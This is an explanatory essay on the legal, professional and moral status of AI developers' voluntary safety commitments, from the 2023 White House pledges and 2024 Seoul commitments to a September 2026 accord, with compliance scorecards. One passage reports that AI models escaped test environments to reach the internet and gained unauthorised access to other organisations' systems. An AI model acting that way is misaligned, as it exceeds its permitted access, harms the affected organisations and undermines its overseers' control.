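# The Legal, Professional and Moral Status of AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments

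## What have AI developers promised, and in what words?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made a series of public safety commitments that no law required. They have signed joint pledges at the invitation of governments and published their own policies on the dangers they test for and the steps they will take. The latest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), all chief executives, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump on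 the same day ordered federal agencies to adopt the name.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump nevertheless called it "morally binding", a phrase Duball quotes in the headline of *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Whether anyone can make a company keep its word is a separate question from whether the company would do wrong by breaking it. A commitment with no legal force of its own might still be an industry custom, which it is merely bad form to break. It might be a rule of a profession, or it might indirectly become a legal duty. It might also be a moral duty, perhaps one strong enough to outweigh profit. Much depends on what the companies said, which has varied over time.

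### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House commitments of 2023 targeted frontier models in a narrower sense, meaning general-purpose models more powerful overall than the industry's existing best. Commitments that mentioned particular models therefore covered only models stronger than any then released, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

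A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. The company writes down a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it will apply stated safeguards. For example, the threshold might be that the model gives such a person substantially more help than ordinary internet searches would. During training and before release, staff run tests, called evaluations, of whether the model can give that help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

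Some thresholds concern what a model can do, while others concern the risk that remains once safeguards are working. Under the second kind, a company can train an extremely capable model and stay below the threshold, as long as it judges its own safeguards to be good enough.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot bring the model's risks below the threshold, because safeguards are not ready or do not work. It is the most demanding commitment a framework can contain, since a company that honours it may have to stop work while its competitors continue.

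### From the White House to Seoul

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July the administration announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The White House fact sheet, quoted in ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of Artificial Intelligence*, described them as commitments that the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately".

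Some of the commitments were fairly specific. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that the companies committed to internal and external security testing before release, and to safeguards against the theft of unreleased model weights. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a law firm's summary, adds a way for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, public reporting of what the systems can and cannot do, and technical means, such as watermarks, of telling users that content is AI-generated. Other commitments were loose. The companies would prioritize research on societal risks and deploy AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed at either.

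Some of the 2023 White House commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but also said that legislation was needed (Michigan Public, 2023). In the full text, the companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September 2023.

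The first company frameworks came soon afterwards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and set security and deployment measures for each level. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to train them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the level concerned.

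OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would grade models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's capacity to act autonomously. OpenAI said it would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

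Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company called its thresholds "critical capability levels" and planned tests to warn it before a model reached one. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols. The second option allowed it to continue without a pause, which the 2023 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI did not allow as clearly. All three companies have since rewritten these documents.

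A few days later, on 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including the main American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments extended the design of the company frameworks to every signatory. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds. It also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

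The Seoul commitments also turned the pause from a policy of individual companies into a joint undertaking. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below the thresholds. No other joint pledge by the industry contains a stronger sentence, because here the companies themselves commit to something they could visibly fail to do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its mitigations have kept a model under them. The earlier part of the same clause is also weaker than it looks, since it commits the companies only to set out the processes they "intend to follow" when a model crosses a threshold.

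### The accord of September 2026

Zients had called for legislation, but by the time of the White House accord, Trump was saying that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A run of security incidents prompted the accord. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the companies had already met the government at the White House in early August to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models.

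The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It centers on four "layers of controls and audits". The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of a company's models, where alignment means roughly whether the models pursue the aims their developers intend. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

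The arrangement concerns who watches whom, and resembles the way a bank or a listed company supervises its accounts. It lacks the central feature of the Seoul commitments, because none of its four layers contains a threshold or obliges a company to stop anything. An auditor could report that every control was operating as intended at a company whose controls allowed it to release a very dangerous model. The signatories also did not settle the question that the Associated Press had raised in 2023. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they named no common auditor and no single method of testing.

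Opinions of the accord differ. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former policy lead at Google, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that it built on measures companies had already taken voluntarily, and that companies still had to work out how to implement it. Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start". A month later, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts still described the accord as having no formal enforcement mechanism.

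The signatories had changed too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been among the original seven in July 2023.

### Five forms of words

These texts, all called "commitments", contain sentences that serve at least five different purposes. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what a company would have to do to go against each one.

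A developer breaks a promise if it fails to do what it promised, whatever its reasons. The signatories of the accord, for example, say that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", so they will have broken their word if they never meet.

A statement of intention is weaker than a promise, because a person can honestly intend to do something and later change their mind. On the day of the first White House commitments, Anthropic announced, in a statement quoted by The Verge Today, that "in the coming weeks" it would "share more specific plans" on cybersecurity, testing and responsible scaling. Anthropic used the word "will", but most readers would take the sentence as news of what the company was working on, and would have felt little wronged by a delay. (The Responsible Scaling Policy appeared about two months later.) Because English uses "will" for promises, plans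 and predictions, the reader also has to consider the occasion and whether the speaker invites anyone to rely on the words.

Most safety frameworks are policies that the company can revise, even where individual sentences in them read like promises. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, for example, it called the framework "exploratory" and said it expected it to evolve significantly. Such a policy binds a company, if at all, only to the version in force. A company that ignores that version acts against its own words, but it does not obviously do so if it first amends the policy by the procedure it announced.

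Someone who recommends an action says it would be right to take, but does not thereby agree to take it. The accord, for example, says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A signatory that neglected them would look hypocritical, having recommended them to its whole industry, but it would not have broken a promise.

A developer that only describes its present practice promises nothing about the future. Duball records that after the signing Huang told reporters, "we're also creating technologies to advance the safety of AI". He would have misled his audience if Nvidia had no such work under way, but his remark did not commit Nvidia to continuing it.

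### Reading the accord closely

On its central point, the accord is worded as a recommendation. Connor Martin criticizes this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He used to negotiate binding agreements with private companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. He writes that any government lawyer there would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had failed to live up to them. By his reading, the word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet, so the leaders of six of the world's richest companies promised the president only a series of meetings.

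Several press reports described the accord in stricter verbs than its own. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* said that it "mandates" the four layers and that companies "must" empower an internal team. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reported each company as saying that it "will" designate a board committee. These reports suggest how an ordinary reader may understand a document with "Joint Commitment" in its title, which could matter where a legal question depends on what the public understood.

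The accord says "should" partly because President Trump also signed it, and he does not train frontier models. Signatories that included him could state a shared belief about what companies should do, but they could not very well promise that "we will" designate a committee of our board.

Martin's case against the wording is incomplete, however, because of a passage that Republic World quotes from the end of the accord. The signatories say that it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law. They add that "regardless of whether this is required of companies", they believe the controls and audits are critical, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The subject has narrowed from every company to "our companies", and "this" can only mean implementing the controls and audits.

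The accord is better read as a promise by the companies to put the four layers in place, in wording that their lawyers could accept. The phrase "are committed to" is ambiguous. An airline that is committed to customer satisfaction has promised its passengers nothing in particular, and a determined lawyer could likewise read the accord as a report on the companies' state of mind. But the companies said they were committed to a definite course of action whether or not the law demands it, which tells others that they need not wait for the law. It is hard to see why six senior executives would sign such a sentence beside the president except to be taken at their word.

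If that is right, the accord's main weakness is what the companies committed to, more than whether they committed to anything. They promised "robust" internal controls, but nobody has said what would make a control robust. A company with a small monitoring team, a friendly evaluator and a board committee that met twice a year could claim to have done everything it signed up to. The Seoul commitments also let each company decide much of what counts as compliance, because the strict undertaking not to develop or deploy depends on thresholds that each developer sets for itself.

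The signatories' opening statement that "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" also bears on Trump's remark. It is a claim about a responsibility companies already have, rather than a promise or a plan, and the signatories do not say that this responsibility comes from their signatures. If the claim is true, part of what is "morally binding" here would bind a developer that had signed nothing, and Microsoft's responsibility for the safety of its models is the same as Google's.

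## How do law, professional codes, etiquette and morality differ?

People use the same words, "must", "should" and "ought", for legal, professional, customary and moral standards. A manager at an AI company might agree that the company ought to follow its safety framework and mean only that well-run companies do. When Trump called the accord "morally binding", he made a much stronger claim. Judging claims like his requires a way to tell moral standards from the other three kinds.

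### Four kinds of standard

A legal duty is a requirement that a court or public authority can enforce. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, Bernard and Joshua Gert distinguish law from morality by its explicit written rules, its penalties, and the officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties.

A professional code is a set of rules that the members of an occupation accept as a condition of practising it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed rules of this general sort in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some rules outside the law apply only within groups that people choose to join, and people may think of these rules as binding because the members agreed to them. Members can often withdraw. For example, a surgeon who gives up surgery no longer has to follow the surgeons' code.

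Etiquette is the set of customary rules of proper conduct, which people can break without wronging anyone. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called such rules "small morals" and gave as examples how one man should greet another or pick his teeth in company. The Blog of the APA's *Doing What's Done* (2025) cites two recent philosophers who rate manners more highly. Sarah Buss thinks that good manners play an essential part in moral life, and Karen Stohr holds that principles of manners are moral principles. Manners can matter morally, since a host who ignores a guest's outstretched hand insults him, and insulting people is usually wrong. But ignoring the hand is an insult only where people greet each other by shaking hands. An industry's customs also resemble etiquette, as long as companies follow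 them only because other companies in the industry do.

Gert and Gert distinguish a descriptive and a normative sense of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a group or person actually accepts. An anthropologist can describe a society's morality in this sense without sharing it. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. If every AI developer came to regard releasing untested models as shameful, that would be a fact about the industry's morality in the descriptive sense, but it would not settle whether releasing them was wrong. A moral duty in the normative sense holds whether or not any authority has laid it down, and breaching it is wrong.

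William Shaw's textbook *Business Ethics* gives a more practical account for managers. On his view, moral standards concern serious harm or benefit to people, take priority over self-interest, and depend on good reasons rather than on anyone's authority. In *Morality, Definition of*, the philosopher David Wong lists similar features among those that philosophers have attributed to morality. He also warns that the word's meaning varies, and that this undermines arguments that assume one definition. Comparing the four kinds of standard in several respects is therefore safer than relying on a single definition. The table gives the typical case for each.

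| Kind of standard | Who makes the rule, and who can change it? | To whom do people owe it? | What follows a breach? | Does it give way to other considerations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, courts and regulators, by recognised procedures | The public, or a particular person who can sue | Fines, damages, court orders, prison | Where the law contains an exception |
| Professional code | The occupation's governing body | Clients, colleagues and the public | Discipline, up to expulsion | Usually to law, but not to the member's own profit |
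| Etiquette | Nobody in particular; it grows and decays with practice | The company one is in, or nobody | A reminder, embarrassment, mild disapproval | Readily |
| Morality | Nobody can change it by decree, though people can take on new duties, for instance by promising | The people whom the act wrongs | Blame, guilt, demands for apology or repair | Seldom, and some philosophers think never to non-moral reasons |

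### Who can change the rule?

A government can announce that some act will become a crime, or cease to be one, on 1 January. Hart points out that it would be absurd to announce that the same act will no longer be immoral from tomorrow. Legal systems have recognised procedures for making and repealing rules, but there could be no moral legislature. Laws can still influence morality over time. A statute that requires honesty in some trade may gradually lead people to expect more honesty there, though legislators can't be certain of this effect in the way they can be certain that a valid statute has changed the law.

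Customs, like morality, cannot be created by decree. Hart retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, of a headmaster at a new English school who announced that, from the start of the next term, it would be a tradition for senior boys to wear certain clothes. But traditions have to develop over time. By the same reasoning, six companies and a president cannot create an industry custom by signing a document. They can recommend a practice, and it may become a custom if enough developers adopt it and come to expect it of one another.

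On Hart's account, the safety commitments could still have created moral duties, even though the companies made them deliberately and on known dates. Hart also recognises special obligations that people incur by entering into relations with others, including the obligation to keep a promise. A woman who promises on Monday to repay £100 on Friday has a duty that she did not have on Sunday. Her promise brings her under the moral rule about promises without changing that rule. For the same reason, only her creditor can release her from the debt, and she cannot cancel it by announcing on Thursday that she has revised her policy on repayment.

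### To whom do people owe it?

The creditor is a promisee, the person who receives a promise. A neighbour who hears of the debt can criticise the borrower for not paying, but cannot release her from the debt. People also owe some moral duties to others they have promised nothing, such as the duty not to injure them, and anyone at risk of injury can object on their own behalf.

Legal duties differ in who can enforce them. A public prosecutor can charge a thief even if the victim has forgiven him, while ordinarily only the parties to a contract can sue over it. A professional body may discipline a member even if the client has no complaint. A breach of etiquette may wrong nobody, as when a guest passes the port to the right at one of the British dinner tables where custom requires passing it to the left.

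### What follows a breach?

According to Hart, legal pressure typically consists of threats of punishment or other unpleasant consequences. Moral pressure typically consists of reminders, such as "That would be a lie" or "That would be to break your promise". The speaker assumes that the listener already respects the rule and would feel guilt or shame at breaking it. Someone who breaks a rule of etiquette may hear only a reminder of the right way to do things.

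Law and morality also treat excuses differently. In morals, "I could not help it" is always an excuse, so someone who does harm by accident after taking every possible precaution escapes blame. Legal systems sometimes refuse that excuse and impose strict liability, or liability without fault. If a developer tested a model as thoroughly as anyone could and still missed a dangerous capability, nobody could fairly blame the developer, but a strict-liability statute could still make it pay for the damage.

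Morality has no officials whose rulings settle disputes. Gert and Gert compare it to a casual game of basketball, in which the players have to agree among themselves on what was a foul, whereas in a professional game the referee decides. No president can settle whether an agreement is morally binding. An agreement can also be morally binding without any means of enforcement, as most promises between friends are.

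Gert and Gert add that a player who dislikes the rules of a game can usually quit, but nobody can quit morality except by ceasing to be capable of following it. A company could likewise escape an industry body's code by resigning, but it would still be responsible for any harm it did.

### Does it give way to other considerations?

Hart thought that a rule's importance depends on how much people must sacrifice their own interests to follow it, and how hard others press them to do so. Rules of manners may be tiresome, but they do not demand great sacrifices. Moral rules can require people to give up a great deal, though philosophers disagree about whether a moral duty always overrides any considerations that conflict with it.

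A law can be unimportant. Even if everyone agrees that it is pointless and should go, it remains the law until somebody repeals it. But a rule is no longer part of a society's morality once nobody there thinks it is worth keeping.

Hart also separates duties from ideals. People take it for granted that others will do their duty, and praise them for it only when it was unusually hard. Heroes and saints do more than duty requires, so others admire them but cannot demand the same of them. Commentators often praise an AI developer for publishing a safety framework, as though it had done something generous. That praise is misplaced if the framework covers only what the developer owes the public anyway, just as it would be misplaced to praise a restaurant for serving food that is safe to eat.

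### Do people distinguish morality from convention?

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that young children confuse morality with convention. Elliot Turiel challenged that belief with a method researchers have used since the 1970s. A researcher describes an act to a child, such as hitting a classmate or breaking a school rule about dress, and asks whether it is wrong and how serious it is. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it or a school had no rule against it.

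In *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) summarise findings that children of three or four typically say hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it, because it causes harm. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) reports that researchers in Turiel's tradition had by then published more than 60 papers. Many concluded that people everywhere respond to moral wrongs in the same distinctive way, judging them to be serious, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever an authority says.

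In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues objected that almost all the evidence came from harms that primary-school children might do to each other in a playground. They asked about a much wider range of harmful acts in an internet study, and the distinctive pattern did not appear. They took this as preliminary grounds for doubting many of the earlier conclusions. Paulo Sousa and two co-authors criticised their argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

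Part of the difficulty is deciding which acts count as moral wrongs before asking people about them. If people excuse a harmful act because an authority ordered it, a defender of Turiel can say that they never saw it as a moral wrong. But if defenders can always say this, no test can refute the theory. Kelly and colleagues face a problem too, because permission sometimes changes what an act is. A boxer doesn't wrong an opponent who agreed to the fight by hitting him, but that doesn't make the rule against hitting people a convention. Similarly, someone who excuses an officer for obeying orders may think there was a good reason for the orders.

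Evidence from different cultures is also mixed. Dahl and Srinivasan report that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but views differ on using force to defend one's honour or to obey an authority. The philosopher David Sackris goes further, considering what moral psychology would look like if researchers abandoned the distinction.

Turiel's question about permission still identifies clear cases well, even if it does not define morality. The harms that safety frameworks address are far from clear cases. A developer that releases a dangerous model raises the chance that a stranger will later use it to do harm, and its directors may have approved the release after a long discussion of the benefits. People who are sure that a teacher's permission cannot make hitting acceptable may be much less sure whether a board's approval can make such a risk acceptable.

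### What is the judgement based on?

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Southwood distinguishes moral from conventional judgements by their grounds, meaning what the person making the judgement would give as its justification. He rejects attempts to distinguish them by form, for instance by saying that moral judgements are universal or unconditional. He also rejects distinguishing them by content, where moral judgements are about something like respect for persons and conventional ones about something like respect for tradition.

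William Edmundson explains in a review for Jotwell that a conventional judgement always rests at least partly on a social practice. A diner who says that the port must be passed to the left would have to mention, if pressed, that this is the local custom. A moral judgement does not rest on a practice in this way, so someone who condemns cruelty only because the neighbours frown on it has not made a moral judgement, even though cruelty is a moral subject. On this account, legal judgements are hardly ever moral ones, because anyone who says that something is the law must ultimately refer to how a particular society makes its laws.

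A practice can still matter to a moral judgement indirectly, by creating the conditions in which a moral principle applies. British drivers keep to the left only by convention. Driving on the right there is wrong because it may kill someone, and the principle that it is wrong to endanger people's lives does not depend on any convention.

Edmundson has doubts about the account. An Oxford don might defend the custom of the port by appealing to a timeless value it expresses, without mentioning the practice, and his judgement would still seem conventional. Edmundson also wonders whether many people's legal judgements are neither moral nor conventional in Southwood's sense. These are objections to a complete classification of judgements, but asking people for their grounds still helps to work out what sort of rule they are applying, especially when they have more than one ground.

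### One rule, several kinds: medical confidentiality

Suppose a doctor in the United States tells her friends over dinner that one of her patients is pregnant. She has probably broken federal health-privacy rules, and she has certainly broken her profession's code, which has required secrecy since the Hippocratic oath. She has also shown bad manners by discussing an acquaintance's medical condition over dinner, and she has betrayed someone who trusted her. The same remark could lead to a fine for her employer, a disciplinary hearing, an awkward silence at the table and a furious patient.

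The four standards overlap here, but a moral duty can remain after the law and professional codes change. If Congress repealed the privacy rules and the medical associations rewrote their codes, a patient who had confided in her doctor before the change could still complain of betrayal. But if everybody knew that doctors no longer kept secrets, later patients could not reasonably expect secrecy unless their doctors had offered it. The moral duty of confidentiality thus depends partly on medical practice, in the indirect way Southwood allows, because the practice shapes what patients trust their doctors to do.

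Law also needs precise limits that would make little sense in morality. American privacy rules, for example, protect a patient's records for 50 years after death, but nobody thinks that revealing a dead patient's secret stops being a betrayal the day that period ends.

The patient can release her doctor from secrecy by consenting to a disclosure, but she cannot excuse the hospital from its legal duty to keep its records secure. Law and morality also make exceptions to confidentiality, though not always the same ones. The law requires doctors to report certain infectious diseases, whatever the patient wants. Most people would also think it right for a doctor to warn someone a patient seriously intended to kill. If the law in some place forbade that warning, the doctor would have a legal duty to keep silent but a strong moral reason to speak.

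### A sentence from a safety framework

A safety commitment, like medical confidentiality, can belong to more than one kind of standard. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the company from deploying models that scored above medium risk, a rule specific enough to compare with law, professional codes, etiquette and morality.

OpenAI made the rule and could change it. No legislature or professional body took part, so in origin the rule is neither a law nor part of a professional code. A single company's policy is not an industry custom either, though similar sentences in other companies' frameworks could help to create one. The effect of a revision on any moral duty is less clear. If releasing a dangerous model would be wrong anyway, revising the rule would not make it right. If the duty comes only from what OpenAI said, the effect depends largely on whether OpenAI made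 a promise or described a policy that everyone knew it might revise.

OpenAI did not say to whom it owed compliance with its Preparedness Framework. The candidates include its customers, its employees, governments, rival developers and the people a dangerous model might harm. Most of the people in that last group have never heard of the framework, but they could still complain of being put in danger. Only someone to whom OpenAI had made a promise could complain that the company broke it, and it is hard to say who that would be, or who could release the company from the promise.

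Suppose OpenAI had released a model it still graded as high risk while that version was in force. Critics who said that serious laboratories do not behave like that would have been appealing to custom. Those who said "You told us you would not do this" or "You have put people in danger" would have been making moral complaints of the kind Hart describes. A regulator might have asked whether the company had misled the public, which would have made the voluntary statement a legal issue.

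OpenAI's rule made no exception for lost revenue or for a competitor's release. Holding back a finished model can cost a developer far more than etiquette demands, so a company that accepted such a loss would show that it considered the rule more than good manners. If it released the model instead, that would show how it regarded the rule, but it could still be obliged to follow it, just as a borrower who treats repayment as optional still owes the money.

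An employee who objected to the release could ask the directors Southwood's question: why did the rule matter? If their only answer was that it was in the framework, they would be treating it as a house rule, which they were free to waive. They might instead say that the public was relying on the company's word, or that the model could help an attacker shut down a hospital. Either would be a moral reason if it were true. The first would depend on what the public had good reason to expect, and the second on what the model could do.

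## Do developers keep their commitments, and what happens when they do not?

A safety commitment with no legal or moral force could still guide a developer's conduct as an industry norm. A norm is a rule that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to criticise those who do not. Evidence of whether AI developers share such norms comes from what the companies do, and from how they and their critics respond when a company breaks a commitment.

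### When is a rule a norm?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her view, a social norm exists in a group when enough members know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). For example, a woman in a bus queue would rather board first, but she waits because the others are waiting and would object if she pushed in. If the others started pushing, she would push too.

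Someone who would refuse to torture a prisoner even if all her colleagues did it is acting on a moral conviction, because her preference doesn't depend on theirs. Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions, such as driving on the left, which nobody is tempted to break once everyone else follows them. Social norms matter where people would gain by breaking a rule that others keep.

A norm can exist on this account without anyone following it. If everyone would queue provided that others did, but nobody believes that others will, then nobody queues, even though everyone would have preferred to. Experiments suggest that such beliefs strongly influence behaviour. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people what earlier participants had done when dividing money with a stranger, or what those participants thought one ought to do. When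 the two messages conflicted, people's beliefs about what others had done better predicted how they divided the money.

Evidence about what AI companies expect of each other is mostly indirect, whereas researchers can ask the participants in an experiment. If a safety commitment is a norm, we would expect most developers to conform to it, others in the industry to criticise those who don't, and the offenders to try to justify themselves instead of denying that the rule applies to them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about states in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), holding that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by pleading an exception confirms the rule.

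### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments of 2023, the last being Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all sixteen companies. They used the wording of the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team resolved their disagreements, which affected about a quarter of the 480 scores. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

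The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

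A zero does not prove that a company broke its commitment, because the companies promised to protect their weights, not to publish how. They also have good reason to hide the details from thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing details that would help thieves.

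Other scores are probably too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they were very unlikely to lose points.

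Bicchieri's distinctions help explain which commitments did well. Every company reported what its models could do, as any business selling a product would. The eight companies whose models produce images or sound still averaged 84% on watermarking. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of a coalition that maintains a common standard for labelling content. Labels are more useful when everybody uses the same ones, so this practice looks more like a convention than a social norm.

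Scores were much lower where compliance is burdensome and brings a company little in return. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. These commitments would most need a norm to support them.

The norm may be stronger within a smaller group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of frontier models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members of a small group can watch each other closely, and the Forum publishes technical reports on how to meet such commitments. But companies that already worked this way may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar about the first seven signatories, which also scored higher than later ones. Nobody can tell from these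 scores what any company would have done if it had not signed.

### Frameworks that are hard to break

Safety frameworks ought to be easier to check, since each company writes its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They judged what each document committed the company to do, not whether the company did it.

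The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible bias, since SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the 54% is harder to dismiss, because some AI company has already made each of the commitments it is based on.

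Loose wording often lets a developer fail to act without breaking its commitment. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including pauses. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it said only "we may notify" them. If xAI told nobody about such an emergency, it would break its commitment under the draft but not under the later version.

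Thresholds raise a similar problem. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. To judge whether a company kept such a commitment, an outsider first has to decide what the commitment meant, and the company can always say it meant something else. The vagueness also makes it hard for a norm to form, since other developers can't expect a company to follow a rule if they can't tell what following it would involve.

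### Who published a framework at all?

By contrast, anyone can check whether a company published a framework, as the 16 original Seoul signatories had agreed to do by February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not honoured the commitment.

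Some counts give six defaulters instead of eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, names 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. It puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The companies had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework for severe risks from frontier models. Neither IBM's summary nor Samsung's framework is obviously that, so eight seems the fairer count.

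Some companies comply late. Nvidia was also on an earlier version of METR's list but has since published a framework. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as of 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

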